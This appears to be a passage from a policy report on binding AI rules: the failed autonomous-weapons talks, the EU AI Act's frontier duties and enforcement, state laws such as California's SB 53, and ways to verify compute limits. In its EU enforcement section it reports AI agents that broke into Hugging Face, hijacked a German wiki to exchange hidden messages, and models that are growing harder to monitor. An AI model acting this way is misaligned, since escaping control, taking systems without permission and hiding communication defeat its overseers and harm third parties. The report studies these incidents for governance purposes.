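About 100 states supported binding rules, according to Deutschlandfunk's *UNO-Gespräche über autonome Waffen enden ohne verbindliche Zusage* (2026). The Vienna Convention provides for a two-thirds majority at treaty conferences, so 86 votes would have been enough even if all 128 parties had voted. Under the CCW's consensus rule, a majority that size still had to make most of the concessions.

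This is mainly because the experts' mandate was running out, so failure to reach a deal would have ended the talks in this forum. Most delegations would have counted that as a defeat, while a government satisfied with existing law would have lost nothing. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," Meyer told reporters on the last night. A delegation that feels it must reach a deal will eventually accept a weaker text.

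The consensus rule also let Russia delay the talks without arguing about weapons, because the rule applied to the agenda and the report as well as the mandate. By the time delegates reached the central question, they had only hours left and had to choose between a weak mandate and none.

They then looked for wording the objector could accept. "Negotiate" suggests that states are aiming for an agreement with obligations, while "elaborate" could describe writing almost anything. Nakamitsu argued that the work would require intensive negotiation whatever the mandate called it, and she may be right about the delegates' daily work. But if Russia refuses a treaty in 2028, it will not be breaking a promise to negotiate one.

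Russia's objection let other doubtful governments keep quiet. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey favoured a non-binding agreement, according to the Guardian report relayed by Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*. But the same report says that European and NATO states were willing to support a new protocol, and France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, so some of the six were probably not firm opponents. A vote would have forced each of them to choose. Without one, it is hard to tell how isolated Russia was.

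Finally, the new mandate includes the words "by consensus", so any party can again object to a paragraph, to the recommendation on legal status, and to the adoption of a protocol in 2028.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia's delegate argued in September that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that nobody has given a convincing reason for further restrictions. Russia also claims that such weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepts that humans should control them but wants each state to decide how. The United States has similarly asked the experts to focus on clarifying how existing rules apply.

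There is a reasonable case for this position. The law of war already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. A commander who releases a machine that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is therefore already breaking the law. A ban might also rule out a future weapon that makes fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier.

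These duties call for judgments about a particular attack, but the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where. The ICRC therefore wants to ban unpredictable systems outright. Austria adds that without common rules each state will interpret the law for itself. Abbott and colleagues observed that this usually happens when international rules are vague. Evidence from the battlefield would make the dispute easier to resolve, but public information often does not show how far a human was involved in a given strike.

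The draft from the last night is awkward for both sides. If existing law is enough, Russia should have had little to lose from a protocol that mostly restated it, so it was presumably worried about where negotiations might lead. But such a protocol would also have required little new of states, and campaigners might have won a binding treaty that changed few weapons.

### Leaving the forum

States that want a treaty could write one outside the CCW, as other treaties' supporters did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could organise their own conference or ask the General Assembly to open negotiations, which it can do by majority vote. Negotiations in the Assembly would also include countries that have not joined the CCW.

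The 163 votes in October suggest that such a resolution could pass, but many of those governments might not want to negotiate without the United States and Russia. South Africa, which supports a negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the subject out of the convention. South Korea and India also want to keep it there.

When the 2021 conference failed, diplomats warned that a ban would be of little use if dozens of countries adopted it but the makers of autonomous weapons did not, according to News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). If Russia, the United States and Israel stayed out, they could keep developing these weapons with no new legal limits and no duty to explain themselves to the treaty's members.

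Staying in the CCW does not solve this problem, because each party consents separately to each protocol. A military power could spend two years weakening the text and then decline to be bound by it. An outside treaty could contain a clear ban and bar its members from buying or hosting the banned weapons. The case for staying is strongest if the main military powers would eventually accept some limits, but in November two of them resisted even the promise to negotiate.

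### What the campaign achieved

The campaign probably helped to put autonomous weapons on the agenda. Governments began formal discussions about a year after the coalition's launch, and its members have attended and lobbied at the talks since. The seven-state proposal resembled the campaign's requests closely enough to suggest that the campaign influenced at least some governments, although Austria and others had their own reasons to want a treaty. The UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president have also pressed for one, including in a joint appeal in October 2023, so the large votes cannot be credited to the campaign alone.

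The draft elements are the most useful product so far. They give all 128 parties, including those that oppose a treaty, a common description of the weapons and an agreed statement that using them lawfully requires human judgment and control. Negotiators of a future treaty, in Geneva or elsewhere, could start from that text.

The campaign has not yet led to a treaty that specifically limits autonomous weapons, though existing humanitarian law still applies to them. It failed to get a one-year mandate to negotiate, and António Guterres's 2026 deadline for a binding instrument will pass without one. Meanwhile, the ICRC says it is seeing more autonomous weapons in combat.

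## How the European Union and national laws made safety duties enforceable

The European Union passes most of its laws by qualified majority, so one government usually can't hold up the others the way one state could at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. A regulation needs the votes of 15 of the 27 member governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, and a majority in the European Parliament. Once adopted, it also binds the governments that voted against it.

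The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is the nearest thing in force to a binding multinational rule on frontier AI safety. It applies in all 27 member countries and also covers developers based elsewhere. According to *EU Begins Enforcing AI Act, Expanding Oversight of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, the rules apply to any provider that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU. An American or Chinese developer must normally either appoint a representative there first or give up a market of about 450 million people, a choice that no summit has ever forced on a developer.

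By early December 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had demanded information from developers under the act and received incident reports, but it was not known to have fined a developer or ordered a model off the market.

### Duties above the compute threshold

Under the working definition in the European Commission's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a general-purpose model is one that can generate language and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train. Its provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

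Models with "systemic risk" carry heavier duties. The act presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure. A developer knows this number before running any tests, but it is a crude measure of danger because a small model trained on the right data could be more dangerous than a large one. The Commission can therefore also designate models below the threshold. A simple majority of the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can prompt it to do so by sending an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is an exception. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt it.

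The provider of a model with systemic risk has five main duties:

1. **Notification.** It must tell the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. **Evaluation.** It must test the model by state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming.
3. **Mitigation.** It must assess and reduce systemic risks, whether they come from developing, selling or using the model.
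4. **Incident reports.** It must record serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, "without undue delay".
5. **Cybersecurity.** It must give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation among the risks. These are much closer to the Seoul summit's concerns than anything in the Council of Europe's treaty.

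"Adequate" and "undue delay" are open to interpretation. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, the five duties rate high on obligation and delegation but low on precision, like the early European competition rules. Courts and officials took decades to make those rules precise, while the EU tried to do the same for the AI duties in under a year.

### How the Code of Practice fills in the duties

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out on 10 July 2025. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted it with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Signing is optional, but a developer that does not sign must still meet the duties behind the code and show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

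The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer preparing to release such a model first writes a framework that defines levels of risk and states which of them it will accept. It sends this framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer then assesses at least four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attack; and harmful manipulation. For each one, it tests the model, estimates the risk and compares the result with its framework. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it or hold the model back.

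The developer must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model resembles one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anybody qualified. Before release, the developer normally sends the AI Office a report with its results and its reasons for going ahead. Afterwards it monitors the model and reports serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

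Frontier developers will recognise most of this, because the drafters built on the safety frameworks and model cards that companies had already promised. The main change is that a regulator now receives these documents and can object to them. A company can still rewrite its own policy, but it would still be bound by the act if it left the Code.

The Code shares two weaknesses with the earlier pledges. Developers still decide how much risk is acceptable, though they must justify their decision. The public may also see less than it would under a well-kept pledge, because the Code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to reduce risk. Mistral, for example, signed the Code but had published no full framework by June 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had given one to the AI Office by then.

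Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so its objections were to the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the rules stifle innovation, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*. The consequences of refusing are modest. Under Commission guidelines, companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

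### Powers, fines and staff

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that the AI Office alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. This avoids a problem with European privacy law, which 27 national authorities enforce at different speeds.

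The AI Office can demand documents. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and the developer must provide access, including to source code. An implementing regulation sets out how this access works and how a company can defend itself before it is fined. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw it from the European market.

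The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7 percent figure in some press accounts is the limit for banned practices such as manipulative AI. Christoph calculates that a fine of 3 percent would cost Google's parent company, Alphabet, more than €9 billion. A company that believed a six-month lead would decide the market might still expect to gain more than that by breaking the rules. Losing the right to sell the model in Europe would probably worry it more.

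If a developer offers voluntary commitments while discussing a systemic risk with the AI Office, the Commission can also make them legally binding on that company without a vote in any legislature. The Commission was not known to have used this power by early December 2026.

The AI Office has few people for such a large job. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI advised the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

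Enforcement may be slow, judging by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph writes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law taking effect, but fined no platform in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, about two years after opening the case. American pressure could slow enforcement further. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under competition rules for digital markets, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened a "very big price".

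### From the first requests to the November questions

Mätzler, whose company represents model providers in Europe, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their heavier duties.

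The EU sent companies two sets of requests, which several press reports merged. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, covered protection against theft, access for external evaluators and monitoring after release. The other asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* reports that Chinese firms were among the recipients but does not make clear which set they received.

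The companies were legally required to answer, but according to Euractiv, the Commission would have had to send a second request before it could fine them for not replying. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists in Lisbon that all the companies had replied by 9 November.

By then the Commission was more interested in the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. According to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had volunteered documents about these incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

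On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, what had happened in Europe and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had filed incident reports, but said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying investigations could follow.

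One filing shows how little the public can check. OpenAI reported to the Commission that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in spring 2026 and used it to exchange messages. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed this but would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without the date, nobody outside the Commission and the company can tell whether OpenAI met the act's requirement to report without undue delay.

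Campaigners wanted the Commission to move faster. In a letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the Commission to use every step available, from evaluations to withdrawal and fines. They also noted that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. For more than three months the Commission had been able to evaluate models, but it was not known to have evaluated any.

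### Does the act cover a model that escapes during a test?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters that the Act may therefore not cover the summer's incidents. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the German think tank cep, argues that the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face came from an unreleased model in an internal test, while the duty to report incidents falls on providers of models already on the market.

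However, the agents in that attack ran on two OpenAI models. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a lobby group for small technology firms, says in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe. If so, the exemption would not obviously help OpenAI with that model, because testing a product already on sale is not pre-release testing. cep's reading is stronger for the other model.

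Another sentence in the act excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption. Agents that break into a live website are acting in the real world, but the act defines such testing as something a company plans, and nobody at OpenAI planned to attack Hugging Face. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. A court may eventually have to decide whether the exemption applies.

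The companies have filed reports anyway, so the dispute has not yet stopped the Commission from learning about incidents. It would matter much more if the Commission tried to impose a fine. The dispute also exposes a gap in the act, which, like the Council of Europe's treaty, exempts most work on unreleased models.

### Statutes outside the EU

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
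|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Notify, evaluate, mitigate, report incidents, secure the model | 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal from the market | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a framework and model reports; report incidents, usually within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
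| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Over 10^26 FLOP for the safety duties | Assess and reduce risks over the system's life; monitor incidents | 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year | January 2026 |
| China, generative AI measures | Public services able to influence opinion | Security assessment and registration of algorithms | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws | August 2023 |

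California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law does not specify how safe the developer's models must be, but it penalises the developer for failing to follow its own framework. This narrows the gap between a company's promises and its conduct, although the developer can weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

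In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also act alone for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. SB 53 allows the state's attorney general to take such a dispute to court, whereas previously only the company's reputation would have been at stake. No penalty was known to have followed.

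SB 53 covers some things the AI Act may miss. A large developer's framework must address the risks of using its models internally, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of those risks. But California's definition of an incident is narrow, because loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. An escape like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

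New York's legislature originally passed a stronger RAISE Act, which would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended law follows California's closely. Illinois legislators have also taken up a bill on frontier developers, SB 315.

South Korea's penalty is too small to deter a frontier developer on its own. The law's requirement that large foreign firms appoint a local representative is more useful, because it gives officials someone to question.

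China's rules differ in that the state can stop a service from launching. A provider whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Much of this concerns political content, and the 2023 measures set no threshold for dangerous capabilities. Baker Botts' *AI Legal Watch* (2026) describes newer rules for autonomous agents and for services that imitate people, with safeguards against emotional dependence. In July 2026, as the rules for services that imitate people were due to take effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would soon disable custom humanlike agents. This is good evidence of a binding rule changing a product, although the product was a chatbot with a personality, not a frontier model with dangerous capabilities.

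Italy has gone beyond fines with a decree that introduced criminal penalties for failing to adopt required safeguards or human oversight. The decree has been in force since 30 September 2026, as Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* reports. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which under EU law include those used for recruitment and credit scoring. Executives of frontier laboratories do not yet face the prison terms that AlgorithmWatch's director had in mind.

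### Congress and the states

The United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI safety. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Congress was not known to have passed it by early December.

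Opponents of the state laws have tried to override them. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' federal funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so California's law stayed in force.

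Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, and that voter surveys linked this partly to concerns about AI and data centres. A Democratic Congress seems less likely to abolish California's rules without replacing them with federal ones. But Trump can veto a strong federal statute, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber. The states will probably keep making most of the binding rules for the next two years.

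### Who wrote the rules, and who weakened them

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 made this look like a serious omission, and in 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the developers of the underlying models.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy nearly got these legal duties removed from the AI Act, arguing that companies should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and both companies had lobbied for lighter rules. The compromise reached that December kept the duties but applied the strictest ones only to the largest models and left much of the detail to a Code of Practice. The Code is therefore partly a product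 of that lobbying, although experts used it to make the duties more precise.

Companies kept pressing for changes after the act became law. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in its main obligations. The Commission kept the start date for the rules on general-purpose models but later proposed delaying the high-risk rules, and the EU adopted the delay in 2026. The high-risk rules will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The same amendments tightened the act in an area where victims were easy to identify, by banning AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7 percent of turnover.

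California's legislature passed two frontier safety bills a year apart, both written by state senator Scott Wiener, and comparing them helps show what company opposition can achieve. The first, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors every year. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, helped sponsor it. OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture investors and several California Democrats in Congress opposed it, while Anthropic gave it qualified support after winning amendments.

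Polls generally found that most Californians favoured the bill, though the size of the majority varied with the wording of the question. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then asked a group of academics to propose a better approach. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

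Wiener put those ideas into SB 53 and left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the duty of reasonable care. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, other companies fought it less hard, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Company opposition probably made the law much less demanding, but did not prevent it. The academics' report allowed the governor to sign a frontier safety law without adopting the one he had rejected. The public favoured a law in both years, so public opinion does not explain why one bill failed and the other passed.

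### What developers did differently

Incident reporting is the clearest change. OpenAI sent the Commission reports on the wiki and on the Hugging Face attack. Earlier, the few developers known to have shared non-public information with governments did so under voluntary agreements. The Commission now has a legal basis to request missing information, which it did in November.

The second change is in what developers publish. Around the turn of 2026, Anthropic and other large developers published frameworks written to meet SB 53. As with the Seoul pledge, the timing suggests that the deadline prompted publication, and the case is stronger here because missing the deadline was illegal. But the companies with the most to publish already had frameworks, and some of the new documents largely repeated the old ones. Better evidence of a deeper change would be a test that a developer had not run before,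 or a safeguard that it strengthened because a regulator objected.

So far, the Commission is not publicly known to have made any developer delay or alter a frontier release. It may have done so privately, since its talks with developers are confidential. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some companies had received no request in August because the AI Office had already been in close dialogue with them for months.

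The prospect of enforcement may also have helped EU bodies gain access to some models. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, its model with unusually strong hacking abilities, before the Commission could compel it to. Anthropic also had commercial and reputational reasons to make the offer, so the law explains only part of its decision.

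### Did EU rules spread abroad?

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted that parts of the AI Act would influence the rest of the world in two ways. Companies might follow EU rules everywhere because offering one version of a product is cheaper than offering two, and foreign legislators might copy the rules. They expected the first effect to be strongest where companies could not easily leave the European market or make a separate version for it, and thought it particularly likely among large American companies selling high-risk systems.

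That last prediction remains untested, because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules. Siegmann and Anderljung wrote before the act included any duties for frontier models, but their reasoning fits those models fairly well. Training a frontier model is very expensive, so a developer is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe. If it tests the model for biological misuse to satisfy the AI Office, its American customers get a model that has passed the same test.

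Developers can easily confine other parts of compliance to Europe. They can report to the AI Office without sending the same report to a regulator in Brazil, and they can switch off a feature or withhold a model for European users only. In 2024, Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models that process images excluded people and companies based in the EU. Meta blamed uncertainty over European rules, mainly those on privacy.

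It is hard to measure how far European rules have changed what companies do elsewhere, because the developers that follow the Code most closely had already promised much of what it contains, and SB 53 took effect during the same period. A convincing case would be a company that had refused a precaution, adopted it for the AI Office and then kept it worldwide, but no such case has come to light.

The evidence that the EU's AI Act influenced laws elsewhere is mixed. South Korea passed its AI law in December 2024, seven months after the EU adopted the Act. Both laws emphasise risk, include labelling rules and use a compute threshold, but South Korea's threshold is ten times higher and its fines are much lower. China had binding rules on generative AI a year before the EU did.

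American states have copied one another more than they have copied the EU. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, which drew on company frameworks and the academics' report. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers that follow the EU's Code as compliant with California's requirements. It wanted to avoid a second set of rules, which is much the same motive Siegmann and Anderljung had described. The legislature did not include this in SB 53, which lets developers use an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents, if the state approves one, but not a European one.

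The Commission does not seem to expect other governments to adopt its rules unprompted. It joined Finland and Norway's Call in September 2026, and after the American midterms it renewed its push for a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. According to Uuk, Virkkunen's reason was that incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

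## How compliance with an AI agreement can be checked

The European Commission depends heavily on what AI companies tell it, but it can fine a company that refuses to answer. A government that wants to know whether a rival state is keeping an AI agreement has no such power, so it needs evidence that would be reliable even if the other side were lying. Collecting that evidence is called verification. By late 2026, inspectors could count chips and find large data centres, but the methods for showing what the chips were doing were mostly untested at scale.

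### What a verifier has to establish

An agreement on frontier AI might limit who trains large models and at what scale, or require certain tests and safeguards before release. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, break the job of checking such rules into four questions:

1. Did the developer really carry out the training it declared, in the way it declared?
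2. Do the declared model, data and code meet the rules, for example by passing a safety test?
3. Are the chips in known data centres doing anything that nobody declared?
4. Does anyone have a large collection of undeclared chips?

A state that wants to cheat will choose the violation least likely to be caught, so a verification system is about as reliable as its weakest check. Monitoring declared data centres perfectly is little use if the state has another one that nobody knows about.

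| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much computing a developer could do | What the chips are doing |
| Buildings and power use | Where a large site is and how hard it is running | Whether it is training a model |
| Training records | The scale, data and methods of a run | Whether the records are genuine and complete |
| Model behaviour | Capabilities and safeguards that show up in tests | What the tests miss |
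| Staff testimony | Hidden projects and false declarations | Whether the witness is honest and knows enough |

Most proposals start with computing hardware because models are hard to inspect. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), current techniques do not let an outside party reliably verify a model's inner workings. A finished model is also easy to copy and hide, unlike the tens of thousands of chips used to train it.

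### A run of 10^26 operations, seen from outside

Suppose an agreement requires governments to declare every training run above 10^26 operations, the threshold California and South Korea already use. A developer has chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, about the same as Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume these average 40 percent of the peak, or roughly 396 trillion operations a second.

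Dividing 10^26 by that speed gives about 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds. Ninety days is nearly 7.8 million seconds, so finishing in that time takes about 32,500 chips. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of other equipment and cooling, the site draws about 45 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, assume closer to 1 kilowatt per chip, which would lower the total to about 33 megawatts.

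A satellite could probably find a site of either size. Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest site that can be reliably detected at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A data centre that large needs cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Electricity records would show a high load that barely changes between day and night, though cryptocurrency mines and some factories have a similar load. Neither satellite images nor electricity records show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. An inspector would have to go inside, count the chips and see the records of their work to find that out.

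The 10-megawatt figure is based on one open-source analysis, whose software recognised every data centre above that size and missed every smaller one in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten also concede that a state trying to hide a site might succeed even if the site held 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes this example.

The run also becomes harder to see if the developer changes how it trains:

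| Version of the run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One site, 90 days | 32,500 | 45 MW |
| One site, a full year | 8,000 | 11 MW |
| Ten linked sites, 90 days | 3,250 at each | 4.5 MW at each |
| Same capability with three more years of better algorithms, 90 days | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |

Sites that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, which slows training. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, but the methods are improving quickly.

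Better algorithms are the bigger problem. The last row of the table uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, the developer could train an equally capable model with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. That is below the threshold in the imagined agreement, so the developer would not have to declare the run.

### Inspections and chip registries

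Satellites can monitor a country without its permission, but most other verification methods require it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods partly by whether they need this permission. Inspections do, and they start with the owner declaring which chips it has and where they are.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an inspection could work under American export controls and suggests that the same methods could later monitor a treaty. The chips' owner would send inspectors its inventory, floor plan and shipping records in advance. On site, the inspectors would check that the number of chips matches the declaration and check the serial numbers of a random sample.

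Inspectors cannot rely on serial numbers alone. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men replaced servers that had already left with non-working replicas carrying copied serial-number labels, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check people's credentials, look for tampered labels and confirm that the equipment runs.

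A registry would cover the time between inspections by tracking each chip from the factory until it is destroyed. This is feasible because few companies can make the parts. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines the factories need.

Response times could also help prove where a chip is. Trusted servers in known places send the chip a coded question and time its answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip must be nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald think regulators could introduce this check within about a year, although nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

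Chips already sold are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million of the rest. The example run would need only about 3 percent of that million.

### Checking records by repeating part of the work

Knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they have computed. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to find out without handing a company's secrets to the inspectors:

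1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip saves a copy of the part of the model that the chip is working on. It also stores a hash of the copy, a short code that would be different if anyone altered the copy.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the stored codes.
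4. For each code, the developer must produce a training record that explains it. The two sides then repeat randomly chosen parts of the training on computers they both trust, to see whether they get nearly the same result.
5. If the record is genuine, it shows how large the run was and whether it broke the rules.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips because a large run leaves traces on so many of them. If the 32,500 chips in the example all hold a usable trace and belong to a company with 100,000 chips, a sample of six would include at least one of them about 90 percent of the time. If they could be anywhere among 10 million chips, inspectors would need to check about 700 for the same chance of finding one.

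Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021, could detect training runs as small as 10^25 operations anywhere in the world. But he assumed there were 10 million chips worldwide, and there are now about twice as many. Many chips already sold also lack the security features needed for the logging he proposed.

The verifier repeats only part of the training, because repeating all of it would take as much computing as the original run. Two honest runs on the same data can give slightly different results, so the verifier has to allow some mismatch. A developer might be able to forge a record that stays within that margin. Researchers have tests for some forgeries but no proof that these tests would catch all of them. Shavit had to exempt some chips from logging because his software could not reliably tell AI training from other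 heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

The shared computers are also a difficulty. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and guard the machines, while the developer controls everything that leaves the room, ideally only a verdict of "pass" or "fail". They list building such facilities as unfinished work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar shared data centre and thought that AI in data centres could be verified within a few years, given serious effort.

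Another source of evidence is the data that moves in and out of a group of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording this traffic so that a verifier can check the developer's account against the record. The proposal does not cover undeclared chips.

### Sensors that need no cooperation from the chip

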